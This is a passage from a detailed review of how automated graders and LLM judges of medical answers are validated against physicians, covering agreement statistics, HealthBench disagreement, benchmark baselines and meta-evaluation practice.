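Ding and colleagues checked agreement on 84 of the items that their physicians had found uncertain, and report that at least two of the three physicians agreed on every item. With two options and no ties, at least two of three raters must always agree. A better test is how often all three agree, which would happen 25% of the time if each chose by coin toss. They also report that all three agreed completely on most dimensions, which is the informative part of their result, especially because the items were chosen for being uncertain.

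The number and type of options also affect raw agreement. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians judged whether each choice in a clinical dilemma promoted a given value, violated it or was neutral. These physicians had helped write or approve the dilemmas, so outside physicians might agree less. For HealthBench, OpenAI asked physicians whether a reply met a particular criterion, and Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed those verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

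The table compares these studies. Its last column shows kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. The values for HealthBench and MedSonor are calculated from published figures.

| Study | What physicians judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | An answer against its rubric | Not given | 0.88, with credit for near-misses |
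| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a short answer is correct | 84.1% | 0.61 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a reply meets one criterion | 78% | About 0.38 |
| Yu and colleagues | Which answer is better, or a tie | 59.6% | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* | Whether a choice promotes a value | 59.0% | 0.53, with credit for near-misses |

The HealthBench physicians have much higher raw agreement than those who judged values, but their agreement corrected for chance is lower. They marked 77% of cases as "met", and two physicians who did this at random would agree 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Their actual agreement of 78% is only about a third of the way from 65% to 100%.

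Yu and colleagues' chance-corrected agreement is a range because it depends on how often the physicians chose a tie. If they used all three options equally, chance agreement would be 33% and the corrected agreement 0.39. If they almost never chose a tie and split evenly between the two answers, chance agreement would be 50% and the corrected agreement 0.19.

Their sample is also small. The 59.6% comes from 18 comparisons, with a 95% interval from 46.0% to 73.8%. The two attending physicians agreed 52.9% of the time, against 59.8% among residents and 60.3% between the two groups. These figures don't show that senior doctors agree less, because 52.9% corresponds to 9 of 17 comparisons, and one more match would have raised it to 58.8%.

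The task probably explains part of the difference between Geng and colleagues' figure and Yu and colleagues'. A physician with a rubric checks one specified point at a time, whereas one who compares whole answers must also decide how much accuracy, tone and caution matter. A written criterion doesn't ensure agreement, though, since the HealthBench physicians had one and still sometimes disagreed.

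### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, a model's reply and one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. To find out why, the two researchers counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and fitted a statistical model that divides each verdict into parts:

verdict = average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

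The physician effect is positive for a lenient physician and negative for a strict one. The criterion effect is positive for criteria that most replies meet. The variance of each part shows how much that part contributes to the differences between verdicts.

| Part | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder, specific to the case | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

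The square root of a variance gives the typical size of an effect, so a typical physician's rate of "met" verdicts is only about 7 percentage points above or below the average, compared with 17 points for a typical criterion. Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points.

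They interpret the remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement, but it must also contain real differences between replies, because their model has no term for a reply's quality. If one reply tells the patient to call an ambulance and another doesn't, physicians may agree completely about both, and the difference still ends up in the remainder. The published figures allow a rough split of the remainder. Two physicians disagree about the same case 22% of the time, and for yes/no verdicts the variance within cases is half that rate, which is 0.11, or 61% of the total variance. Most of the remainder is therefore disagreement, but about 23% of the total variance comes from case differences that physicians agree on.

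Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and that disagreement did not differ significantly between any two medical specialties. A program that used features such as the length of the criterion and the reply scored 0.58 at telling disputed cases from agreed ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Programs that used the meaning of the full text scored slightly below 0.5. Developers therefore can't easily predict which items will need a third physician.

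The quality of the reply predicted disagreement better. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on middling ones. Where they marked more than 94% of verdicts as "met", they disagreed on only 1.9% of cases. Some of this pattern is automatic, because split votes make a reply look middling. After Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for this, quality explained only about 3% of disagreement. The evidence for agreement on bad replies is also weaker than for good ones. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases where fewer than half the verdicts were "met", but that group mixes bad replies with middling ones.

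### Missing context and how to write questions

In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across these groups. Their most useful result for question writers concerns missing information.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
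| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement are the disagreement rate divided by the agreement rate. They are 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 when context is missing and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15 when there is no uncertainty, a ratio of 2.55.

Surprisingly, real medical ambiguity had no effect. This may be because the criteria often test whether a reply admits the uncertainty, which two physicians can agree on even if they would treat the patient differently. In *MedKIT* (2026), by contrast, two clinicians scored 100 answers and disagreed mostly about whether two treatments were equivalent or about open-ended recommendations with several reasonable answers. Medical ambiguity may therefore matter more when clinicians score an answer as a whole.

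Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" and the reply is "Yes, with food." One physician pictures a healthy adult and approves, while another pictures a patient on warfarin and marks the reply as unsafe. The question's author could prevent this disagreement by adding that the user is 34, has healthy kidneys and takes no other medicines. But if every question were this complete, the benchmark couldn't test whether a model asks for missing facts. The author could instead leave the question as it is and write the criterion "asks about other medicines before recommending ibuprofen", which would give both physicians the same point to check.

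Borgohain and Mariathas expect only a modest benefit from such changes, because the uncertainty categories explain just 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. That may be too pessimistic. Across the three groups in the table, physicians disagreed on 19.2% of cases. If the cases with missing context had the same disagreement rate as those without uncertainty, the overall rate would fall to 13.3%, removing almost a third of the disagreements. This is a best case, because conversations with missing context may also have criteria that are harder to apply.

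### Yes/no criteria and rating scales

Developers can also try to reduce disagreement by changing how physicians record their judgments. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025), from Google, compared yes/no criteria with Likert scales, on which raters choose a number, for example from 1 to 5, using questions about metabolic health, including diabetes and obesity. With a scale, raters might score how well an answer uses the patient's data, whereas with a yes/no criterion they might check whether it mentions the patient's blood sugar.

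Raters agreed significantly more on the yes/no criteria than on the rating scales. Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from the raters. Dividing each broad question into specific ones made the list too long for people to complete, so the researchers had Gemini select the criteria relevant to each answer. The shorter list kept the higher agreement, cut evaluation time by more than half and took less time than the rating scales.

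Gemini's selection of relevant criteria matched that of three medical experts 77% of the time. Its mistakes had little effect on agreement among the raters, but agreement is a weak test of the selection. If Gemini drops a criterion about kidney function, none of the raters will check it, and they may still agree perfectly on the remaining criteria.

The yes/no criteria were also better at detecting missing information. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, a model answered health questions once with their full data and once without the most relevant test results. An automated grader consistently gave the second set lower scores when it used yes/no criteria, but not when it used rating scales.

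These results support using yes/no criteria to check for specific content. A rating scale is still useful when quality is a matter of degree, such as how clearly an answer explains a risk. HealthBench also uses yes/no verdicts, but its physicians disagree on more than a fifth of cases, so the format removes only some of the disagreement.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

Disagreement between physicians limits how high even an ideal grader can score. If a grader always gave the majority verdict and were compared with one randomly chosen HealthBench physician per case, its score would depend on how the 22% disagreement was distributed across cases. If physicians were evenly split on 44% of cases and unanimous on the rest, the grader would match the chosen physician 78% of the time. If the disagreement were spread evenly, with about 87% of physicians on the majority side of every case, the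 grader would match 87% of the time. An agreement of 80% could therefore be close to the best possible.

*MedKIT* shows that a grader's apparent errors can be larger when clinicians disagree. On one of its two measures, GPT-4o's scores differed from the clinicians' consensus by an average of 0.31 when the clinicians agreed and 1.82 when they didn't. If the consensus is an average, some of this increase is unavoidable. When one clinician gives an answer 1 and the other gives it 5, the average is 3, so a grader that fully agrees with either of them will be off by 2.

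If physicians' errors are mostly random, a perfect grader will agree more often with their majority vote than with a single physician. Suppose each physician gives the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect grader would match a single physician 80% of the time, the majority of three physicians 90% of the time, and the majority of nine 98% of the time.

This also explains how a grader can match the majority better than one physician can. In the same example, a fourth physician would match the majority of the other three only 74% of the time, because that physician's own errors add to the panel's. A grader that is right 90% of the time would match it 82% of the time.

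A fair comparison between an automated grader and a physician must leave the physician's own vote out of the majority label. Philipp and colleagues did this and found a kappa of 0.71 between one physician and the majority of the other nine. The best automated grader came close, with a kappa of 0.69 against the majority of all ten. Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.61, so comparing the grader only with that figure would have wrongly suggested that it outperformed a physician.

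*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that, with ties excluded, a language model judging counselling replies agreed with the clinicians' majority on overall preference more often than pairs of clinicians agreed with each other. A majority is easier to match than an individual, but the model also agreed with individual clinicians more often than they agreed with each other.

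A grader can match the majority more often than a typical physician does without having better medical judgement. If 60% of physicians would prescribe an antibiotic at once and 40% would wait, a grader that always favours prescribing at once will nearly always match the majority of a large panel, while a typical physician will match it only 60% of the time. A majority vote also doesn't correct an error that most physicians share. If most of a panel overlooks a drug interaction, a grader that detects it will be marked wrong.

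## Choosing baselines and reading the scores

Disagreement among physicians limits how high a grader can score. Baselines show how much of its score could come from something simpler than medical judgement. On one set of cases in *CLR-voyance*, the best grader picked the same answer as physicians in 78% of pairs, but a rule that always picks the longer answer would have matched them in nearly 99%.

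### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | What a clearly higher score rules out |
|---|---|
| Guessing | The grader was lucky |
| Always picking the longer answer | The grader only responds to length |
| A general reward model | Training on ordinary chat is enough |
| A medical verifier | Checking the final answer is enough |
| A medical chat model | Medical training alone is enough |
| A leading LLM judge | Prompting an existing model works just as well |
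| One physician against the others | Physicians agree with each other more than with the grader |

The score for random guessing can be calculated without an experiment, but it depends on the benchmark's format. Guessing scores 50% on pairs and 20% when a grader must find the best of five answers, as in half of PRMB. On MedPRMBench, where about a third of the steps are faulty, tossing a coin for each step would give a PRMScore of about 49, never reporting an error would give about 40, and reporting an error at every step would give about 26. Meditron3-8B, a medical chat model that Zheng and colleagues tested, scored 46.8 and found only 9.7% of the faulty steps. Without the coin-tossing score for comparison, a reader might mistake 46.8 for a sign of weak but real ability.

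None of the published tests covers every baseline.

| Test | Longer answer | General reward model | Medical verifier | Medical chat model | Leading LLM judge | Individual physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMedical-Bench | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Med-RewardBench | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Medical RewardBench | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| PRMB | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
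| MedPRMBench | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *CLR-voyance* | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

For MedPRMBench, the general reward models are process reward models trained on mathematics, and the verifier is a medical process reward model. Several groups report how often physicians agreed with one another, but only Zhou and colleagues scored both individual practitioners and the graders against the same labels.

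The longer-answer rule is the strangest baseline to omit, since it takes only a few lines of code. PRMB and Medical RewardBench control for length, which reduces its influence but doesn't show how much remains.

### A test against physicians who agree

In *CLR-voyance*, four physicians compared answers by the project's model, CLR-voyance-8B, with answers by GPT-5, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and Qwen3-8B, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Two orthopaedic surgeons judged spine cases and two family doctors judged obesity cases. Five LLM judges then compared the same answers. The researchers scored the LLM judges only on pairs where both physicians had made the same choice, about 74 for spine and 133 for obesity.

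| Grader | Spine | Obesity |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 78.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 69.2% |
| Always picking the longer answer | 98.7% | 77.9% |

The last row comes from the researchers' check for length bias, which used a few more pairs. The length rule beats every judge by at least 20 points on the spine cases and does about as well as GPT-4.1-mini on the obesity cases.

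The surgeons chose the longer answer in 78 of 79 pairs, but this doesn't prove they judged by length. CLR-voyance-8B usually wrote the longer answer, averaging about 8,300 characters to GPT-5's 3,000, so a rule that always picks CLR-voyance-8B would match their choices just as often (98.7%). The surgeons' comments show that they valued exhaustive lists, while the family doctors wanted the answer first and fewer unnecessary tests. But the surgeons' median decision times were 13 and 18 seconds, far too short to read 8,300 characters. If the timer included their reading, they may have rewarded answers that merely looked thorough.

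The judges did worst on the spine pairs that compared CLR-voyance-8B with GPT-5. The surgeons preferred CLR-voyance-8B in all 22 pairs that counted. MedGemma-27B agreed with them in 9, three other judges in 2 or 3, and GPT-5 in none, because it picked its own answer every time. When the same two models were compared on obesity, all five judges matched the family doctors in 72% to 80% of pairs. The same judge can therefore score very differently depending on which specialists supplied the labels.

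In the table, no single judge is best for both groups, as the researchers conclude, but MedGemma-27B comes first on spine and trails Qwen3-32B on obesity by one pair. A developer who had to choose one of the five could reasonably choose MedGemma-27B.

This test can't supply a physician baseline, because each physician agrees with the consensus by definition. Across all the pairs that two physicians rated, with ties allowed, the surgeons agreed on 78.2% and the family doctors on only 47.4%. The judges' 85% on obesity therefore comes from the pairs that were easiest to agree on.

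### ProMedical-Bench and its 230 safety pairs

Geng and colleagues tested the widest range of graders. The proficiency and safety columns below show accuracy on single criteria, and the last column shows accuracy on the overall preference.

| Grader | Type | Model released | Proficiency | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMedical-RM-8B | The group's own reward model | 2026 | 90.26% | 87.39% | 86.55% |
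| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | May 2025 | 90.84% | 80.00% | 78.55% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | LLM judge | July 2025 | 89.10% | 79.20% | 77.45% |
| GPT-5 | LLM judge | August 2025 | 92.06% | 77.39% | 76.42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | LLM judge | November 2025 | 91.20% | 65.65% | 64.80% |
| Qwen3-8B | Small LLM judge | April 2025 | 49.74% | 65.64% | 64.30% |
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B | General reward model | 2024 | 79.39% | 60.43% | 58.95% |
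| HuatuoGPT-o1 | Medical chat model | 2024 | 66.37% | 59.57% | 55.40% |
| Meditron-70B | Medical chat model | 2023 | 64.88% | 57.20% | 53.40% |
| medical_o1_verifier | Medical verifier | 2024 | 77.16% | 53.04% | 51.10% |

On safety, ProMedical-RM is 7 to 22 points ahead of the four leading LLM judges. On proficiency and excellence, it leads none of them by more than 4 points. Over all 5,505 single-criterion comparisons, GPT-5 scores slightly higher than ProMedical-RM (91.4% against 90.7%). The medical chat models do badly throughout. Meditron-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as PairRM-LLaMA3-8B but scores 14 points lower on proficiency, so neither size nor medical training makes a model a good grader.

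The safety result rests on 230 pairs. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

ProMedical-RM chose correctly in 201 pairs, or 87.39%, give or take 4.3 percentage points. It leads DeepSeek-R1 by 17 pairs, slightly more than chance would normally produce. DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-5 by only 6 pairs, which is little evidence that it is better. The medical verifier chose correctly in 122 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five.

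An appendix to the same paper gives ProMedical-RM's safety score as 77.39%, which would mean 178 correct pairs and no lead over GPT-5. This is probably a copying error, because 77.39% is GPT-5's score in the main table and a second table repeats 87.39% for ProMedical-RM. The group's main claim depends on which figure is right. The text also ranks Meditron-70B below every reward model overall, but the medical verifier, which the paper counts as a reward model, scored lower than Meditron-70B.

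The overall scores are harder to explain. Each is 0.8 to 4.2 points below the same grader's safety score. Geng and colleagues say the safety veto caps overall accuracy at safety accuracy, but the veto can decide at most 29% of the items. Qwen3-8B was close to guessing on proficiency and excellence. If it was right on 66% of the items that safety decides and guessed on the rest, it would score about 55% (0.29 × 66% + 0.71 × 50%), yet its reported score is 64.30%. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 should score near 88% instead of 76%, unless it raised many false alarms about safe answers. Until someone explains the calculation, the overall column is best treated as a second version of the safety score, with the same wide margins.

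Geng and colleagues also chart their results on each of the five dimensions. They describe ProMedical-RM as balanced across all five. It matches DeepSeek-R1 on completeness and context awareness, and beats PairRM-LLaMA3-8B and the medical verifier on every dimension. Qwen3-8B scores especially low on communication.

*CLR-voyance* gives figures for a similar breakdown. Its physicians marked whether answers met each criterion, and Qwen3-32B marked the same criteria.

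| Dimension | Kappa between Qwen3-32B and the physicians |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.53 |
| Completeness | 0.46 |
| Instruction following | 0.39 |
| Context awareness | 0.37 |
| Communication | 0.24 |

The order is plausible, since a physician's verdict on a fact depends less on taste than a verdict on style. Replacing Qwen3-32B with another grader wouldn't have helped much, because kappa over all dimensions was between 0.40 and 0.42 for every grader tested, including GPT-5.

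### The advantage of training on the test's own pipeline

ProMedical-RM's training data came from the same pipeline as the test. The same three models wrote the answers for both, and the same model probably labelled the single-criterion pairs. Using separate questions stops the reward model from memorising the test, but it still learns the pipeline's conventions, which the other graders in the table could not learn.

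The wording of the instructions for comparing two answers could affect the scores a great deal. The instructions are to choose the answer that "better follows the instruction and criteria", but a safety criterion names a forbidden behaviour, such as claiming to be a doctor. An LLM judge that took the instructions literally would therefore pick the answer with the violation. If the tested judges received these instructions, that might explain why Gemini 3 Pro was right on about 92% of excellence pairs and only 66% of safety pairs. A reward model trained on thousands of labelled examples would learn the intended meaning from the labels.

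The group's own experiments also suggest that their reward model has an advantage because the benchmark shares rubrics and writers with its training data. When they removed all safety pairs from the training data, the model's safety score fell to 79.20%. They compare this to the behaviour of the untrained base model, but Qwen3-8B scored 65.64% and PairRM-LLaMA3-8B scored 60.43%. The remaining data therefore added 14 to 19 points on safety. Some of that gain may come from general skill at comparing medical answers, and the rest from familiarity with the rubrics and the three writers.

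Two of the judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, may also have had an advantage because they wrote some of the candidate answers. Only three models wrote answers, so any pair by two different models includes at least one answer from these two. Both scored slightly above GPT-5, but by too few pairs to show that judging their own answers helped them.

The gap between trained and untrained graders is just as large on MedPRMBench. Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on 6,870 questions from their own pipeline, and it reached a PRMScore of 86.6. The best of 20 prompted models, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4, and four medical chat models with 8 or 9 billion parameters scored between 55.1 and 57.9. The group's word-frequency classifier scored about ten points higher than the medical chat models, though on a different sample, so a simple program that has learned what this benchmark's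 errors look like may beat models trained on medicine.

Zheng and colleagues fairly mark their own model's result as a reference and leave it out of the ranking. They also tested the model on two mathematics benchmarks without further training, and on each it beat six of nine process reward models trained on mathematics. So it must have learned something about faulty reasoning in general, and not only patterns specific to the models that generated the medical errors.

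GPT-5.4, which was available by April 2026, is the newest model to score highest among the prompted judges on any of these benchmarks. The published scores don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would judge medical answers.

The advantage seems much smaller on Medical RewardBench. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested five reward models, including their own UltraMedRM-8B, which was trained on data from the same pipeline.

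| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Human | Length | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraMedRM-8B | 94.12% | 73.47% | 77.30% | 77.22% | 80.53% |
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B | 95.80% | 72.70% | 74.85% | 70.56% | 78.48% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 92.86% | 70.41% | 73.62% | 67.22% | 76.03% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 89.50% | 72.96% | 73.01% | 68.33% | 75.95% |
| UltraRM-13B | 90.34% | 73.98% | 69.33% | 66.67% | 75.08% |

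UltraMedRM-8B beats PairRM-LLaMA3-8B by 12 pairs on the length set, where the two answers in each pair are equally long. On each of the other sets, the two models are within 4 pairs. The hard set doesn't separate the five models, since the best and worst differ by only 7 of 196 pairs, less than the margin of about 6 points on each score. General reward models may do well on this benchmark because it tests which answer is better overall, which is what they were trained to judge. ProMedical-Bench instead tests single criteria and forbidden behaviours.

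The mean gives each set equal weight, so a grader that copied GPT-4's original ranking in every pair would score 75%, about the same as three of the reward models. The table includes no LLM judge, so it doesn't show whether training a medical reward model was better than prompting GPT-4 again.

Geng and colleagues later used this benchmark to test their way of writing rubrics. They relabelled the UltraMedical training data with their rubrics and trained new reward models on it. With a Llama-3 model the same size as UltraMedRM-8B, the mean rose from 80.53% to 81.86%, equivalent to about 10 of the 777 pairs. It reached 84.17% when the reward model also received the individual criteria and the rubrics drew on medical literature. These gains, measured on another group's questions, are much smaller than ProMedical-RM's lead on its own benchmark.

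### Small differences on Med-RewardBench

Ding and colleagues published their results on medical images in August 2025, so the leading models they tested are now old. OpenAI's o1 scored 68.86%, Qwen2-VL-72B 65.27%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 63.51% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60.26%. Five medical models scored between 51.33% and 57.84%.

With 1,026 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of 3 points either way, so the 3.6-point gap between o1 and Qwen2-VL-72B could be chance. Med-Flamingo, the lowest-scoring medical model, is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The other four medical models score better than guessing, but not by enough to be useful.

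The real margins may be wider, because the scores for single organs don't fit the stated number of questions. The benchmark lists 80 questions about the heart, but most models' scores on them are even whole numbers, such as 54% or 58%. A score of 54% would mean 43.2 correct answers out of 80, but exactly 27 out of 50. The same check on all 13 organs suggests that the scores come from about 760 questions, which would widen the margin for scores near 60% to about 3.5 points.

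Ding and colleagues interpret the organ scores as signs of strength in particular fields, such as heart imaging. That is risky with 32 models because some can score well by chance. If all 32 guessed on every question, the best would typically score about 62% on 80 questions and about 65% on 50.

Training a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to imitate the outputs of Qwen2-VL-72B raised its score as a judge from 52.16% to 57.46%. Preference training, which taught it to favour those outputs over outputs from a 2-billion-parameter model, raised the score only to 54.91%.

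The second gain is 2.75 points, or about 28 questions. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.3 points, so the gain could be chance. A sharper test is possible because the model answered the same questions before and after training. Let d be the number of questions it got right only once. Chance alone would usually keep the net change within 1.96 × √d, so a net gain of 28 exceeds that range only if d is below about 204, a fifth of the questions. For comparison, two graders guessing independently would have a d of about half the questions. Ding and colleagues don't report d, so the case for preference training is weak. The gain from imitation is nearly twice as large and more convincing.

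Both gains look modest beside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the next version of the same small model, which scored 64.99% without being trained as a judge. Developers can easily miss this if they compare a trained judge only with the model they started from.

At least two of the overall scores also seem to be wrong. For nearly every model in the table, the overall score is the unweighted average of its 13 organ scores. But GPT-4o's organ scores average 56.3% and its overall score is printed as 52.06%, while Llama-3.2-Vision's average 56.5% and its overall score is printed as 54.00%. The correction would matter most for GPT-4o, because it would raise a score compatible with guessing to one that is too high to be explained that way.

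### Choosing among five replies

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 graders on counselling replies, first against one flawed reply and then against four at once.

| Grader | One flawed reply | Four flawed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (general reward model) | 86.46% | 67.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini (LLM judge) | 83.68% | 62.66% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (general reward model) | 83.65% | 60.92% |
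| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (LLM judge) | 77.96% | 73.44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (small LLM judge) | 65.13% | 40.01% |

They take the drop between the columns as a sign that pairs overestimate how well graders would do in practice. Part of the drop is only arithmetic, since guessing falls from 50% to 20%. A fairer comparison is how far each grader gets from guessing to a perfect score:

(score − guessing) / (100% − guessing)

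For the top reward model this falls from 73% to 59%, but for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp it rises from 56% to 67%. The four-reply test therefore isn't simply a harder version of the same test, and a developer who wants a grader for best-of-N sampling should give it more weight.

The benchmark's physician baseline is its most useful feature. The best reward model scores 86%, which only matches the lowest-scoring of the three practitioners who checked a sample of the pairs. The comparison is rough because the reward model was scored on all 6,948 pairs, while the practitioner was scored on 200, giving a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

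The reward model's 0.8-point margin of error assumes that the pairs are independent, but each of the 118 clients supplies about 59 of them. If errors on pairs from the same client have a correlation of only 0.05, the margin doubles to about 1.6 points. Resampling by client instead of by pair would give a better estimate.

An LLM judge's score also depends on its prompt. When Zhou and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct review and revise its own verdicts, its accuracy on pairs fell from 65.13% to 48.00%, no better than guessing. With retrieved material on cognitive behavioural therapy, its accuracy was 69.50%. The same material raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 83.68% to 85.82%, within a percentage point of the best reward model. A judge with one untuned prompt is therefore too weak a baseline for a reward model that took weeks to train.

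## Checking an automated grader against physicians

A published benchmark score shows how well a grader handles that benchmark's questions and rubrics. Developers who use the grader on other questions need to check it again by comparing its verdicts on those questions with physicians' verdicts. This check is called a meta-evaluation.

### How to run the check

1. Fix the rubric, then draw a sample of answers that includes good, middling and bad ones.
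2. Have at least two physicians label every answer independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. Compare the grader with the physicians, and the physicians with one another, on the same answers and with the same statistic.
4. Do this separately for each criterion, or for each dimension if there are too many criteria.
5. Repeat the check whenever the grader, its prompt, the rubric or the kind of answer changes.

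*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice. It suggests starting with 50 to 100 scored answers from a handful of cases and including answers from both weak and strong models. A strong model's answers get mostly high scores, so they show little about how the grader scores poor ones.

A sample of that size can expose a bad grader, but it can't measure precisely how well a grader catches a rare failure. Suppose 15 of 100 answers omit a necessary warning and the grader flags 10 of the omissions. Its recall is 67%, but the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 85%. Getting the margin down to 10 points either way would take about 85 omissions, or nearly 570 answers at the same rate. Developers can save labour by deliberately adding bad answers, but the overall agreement then no longer shows how the grader would do on ordinary answers.

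Average agreement across all criteria can hide poor agreement on one of them. In *CLR-voyance*, for instance, Qwen3-32B agreed with physicians far more on accuracy than on communication. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of second opinions on difficult cases, calibrated its judge separately for each criterion, using 110 cases and keeping 190 others for the benchmark itself.

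Many published checks are much less thorough. *MEDIC* (2024), an evaluation of clinical language models, compared three judges with one clinician on 73 questions. With only one clinician, it could not measure how much clinicians disagree with each other. It also relied on the mean difference between the judge's and the clinician's scores, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that scored half the answers two points too high and the other half two points too low would have a mean difference of zero.

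*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used no human experts to validate their judge. The other 36 used a median of three.

### What it means to match a physician

OpenAI tested HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts on whether replies met particular criteria. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Li, Akhtar and colleagues report that agreement ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between the model and physicians and from 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians, presumably across the benchmark's themes. The overall score of 0.709 can be slightly above the model's range because it is calculated from pooled verdicts.

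This standard is modest, judging by the agreement rates in Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of the same verdicts. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians agreed 78% of the time. Both therefore said "not met" in about 12% of cases, roughly half of the 23% that a single physician marked that way. Scoring one physician against another gives an F1 of 0.52 for "not met" and 0.86 for "met", or a macro F1 of 0.69. A grader at this level can miss about half of the failures that a given physician would mark.

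Matching a single physician also doesn't show that the grader is correct. Suppose a physician gives the right verdict 88% of the time. The table compares two made-up graders that agree with this physician equally often.

| | Grader with independent errors | Grader that shares half of the physician's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and physician both right | 77% | 73% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Agreement | About 79% | 79% |
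| Grader's true accuracy | 88% | 79% |

The second grader is wrong far more often, but it makes up the lost agreement by repeating the physician's mistakes. Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that a grader may share gaps in knowledge with the model it grades if both come from the same family. If physicians miss the same things, high agreement will hide these gaps. To detect them, developers need cases whose correct verdict is known independently of a physician's opinion, such as an answer with a deliberately inserted dosing error.

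In the German study by Philipp and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was the only one of nine graders to come close to the physicians' standard. The next best, GPT-5.4 Mini, had a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 for physicians. The small model Gemma 3 4B had a kappa of 0.33.

Even the best grader differed from physicians in how often it declined to judge an answer. Physicians declined more often on harder questions, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini had the same option but never used it in 19,000 verdicts each. The majority label counts only the physicians who gave a verdict, so the agreement figures don't show whether a grader should have declined. A developer could send answers to a human whenever two graders disagree, but would first have to check that graders disagree on the answers physicians find hard.

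### How agreement depends on the task

Li, Akhtar and colleagues found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation tasks, 0.64 to 0.79 on semi-structured ones, and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. These figures mix different statistics, so the gaps between them are approximate. Agreement on complex tasks is also low partly because clinicians disagree with one another. In MedHELM, a large set of medical tests, a panel of models reached an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

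Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and compared the results of those that reported a common measure.

| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies compared | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

Judges did better at checking facts in hospital summaries (0.89 raw agreement over 13,290 statements) than at grading mental health counselling (0.73). Individual studies fit this pattern. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of at least 0.97 against one clinician on simple extraction tasks, such as finding a diagnosis's position in a list. The judge in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* sorted replies to patients' questions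 about surgery into four defined categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.85).

*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* instead used GPT-4o to rank whole answers on accuracy, relevance and conciseness together, and GPT-4o's ratings differed significantly from those of the human reviewers.

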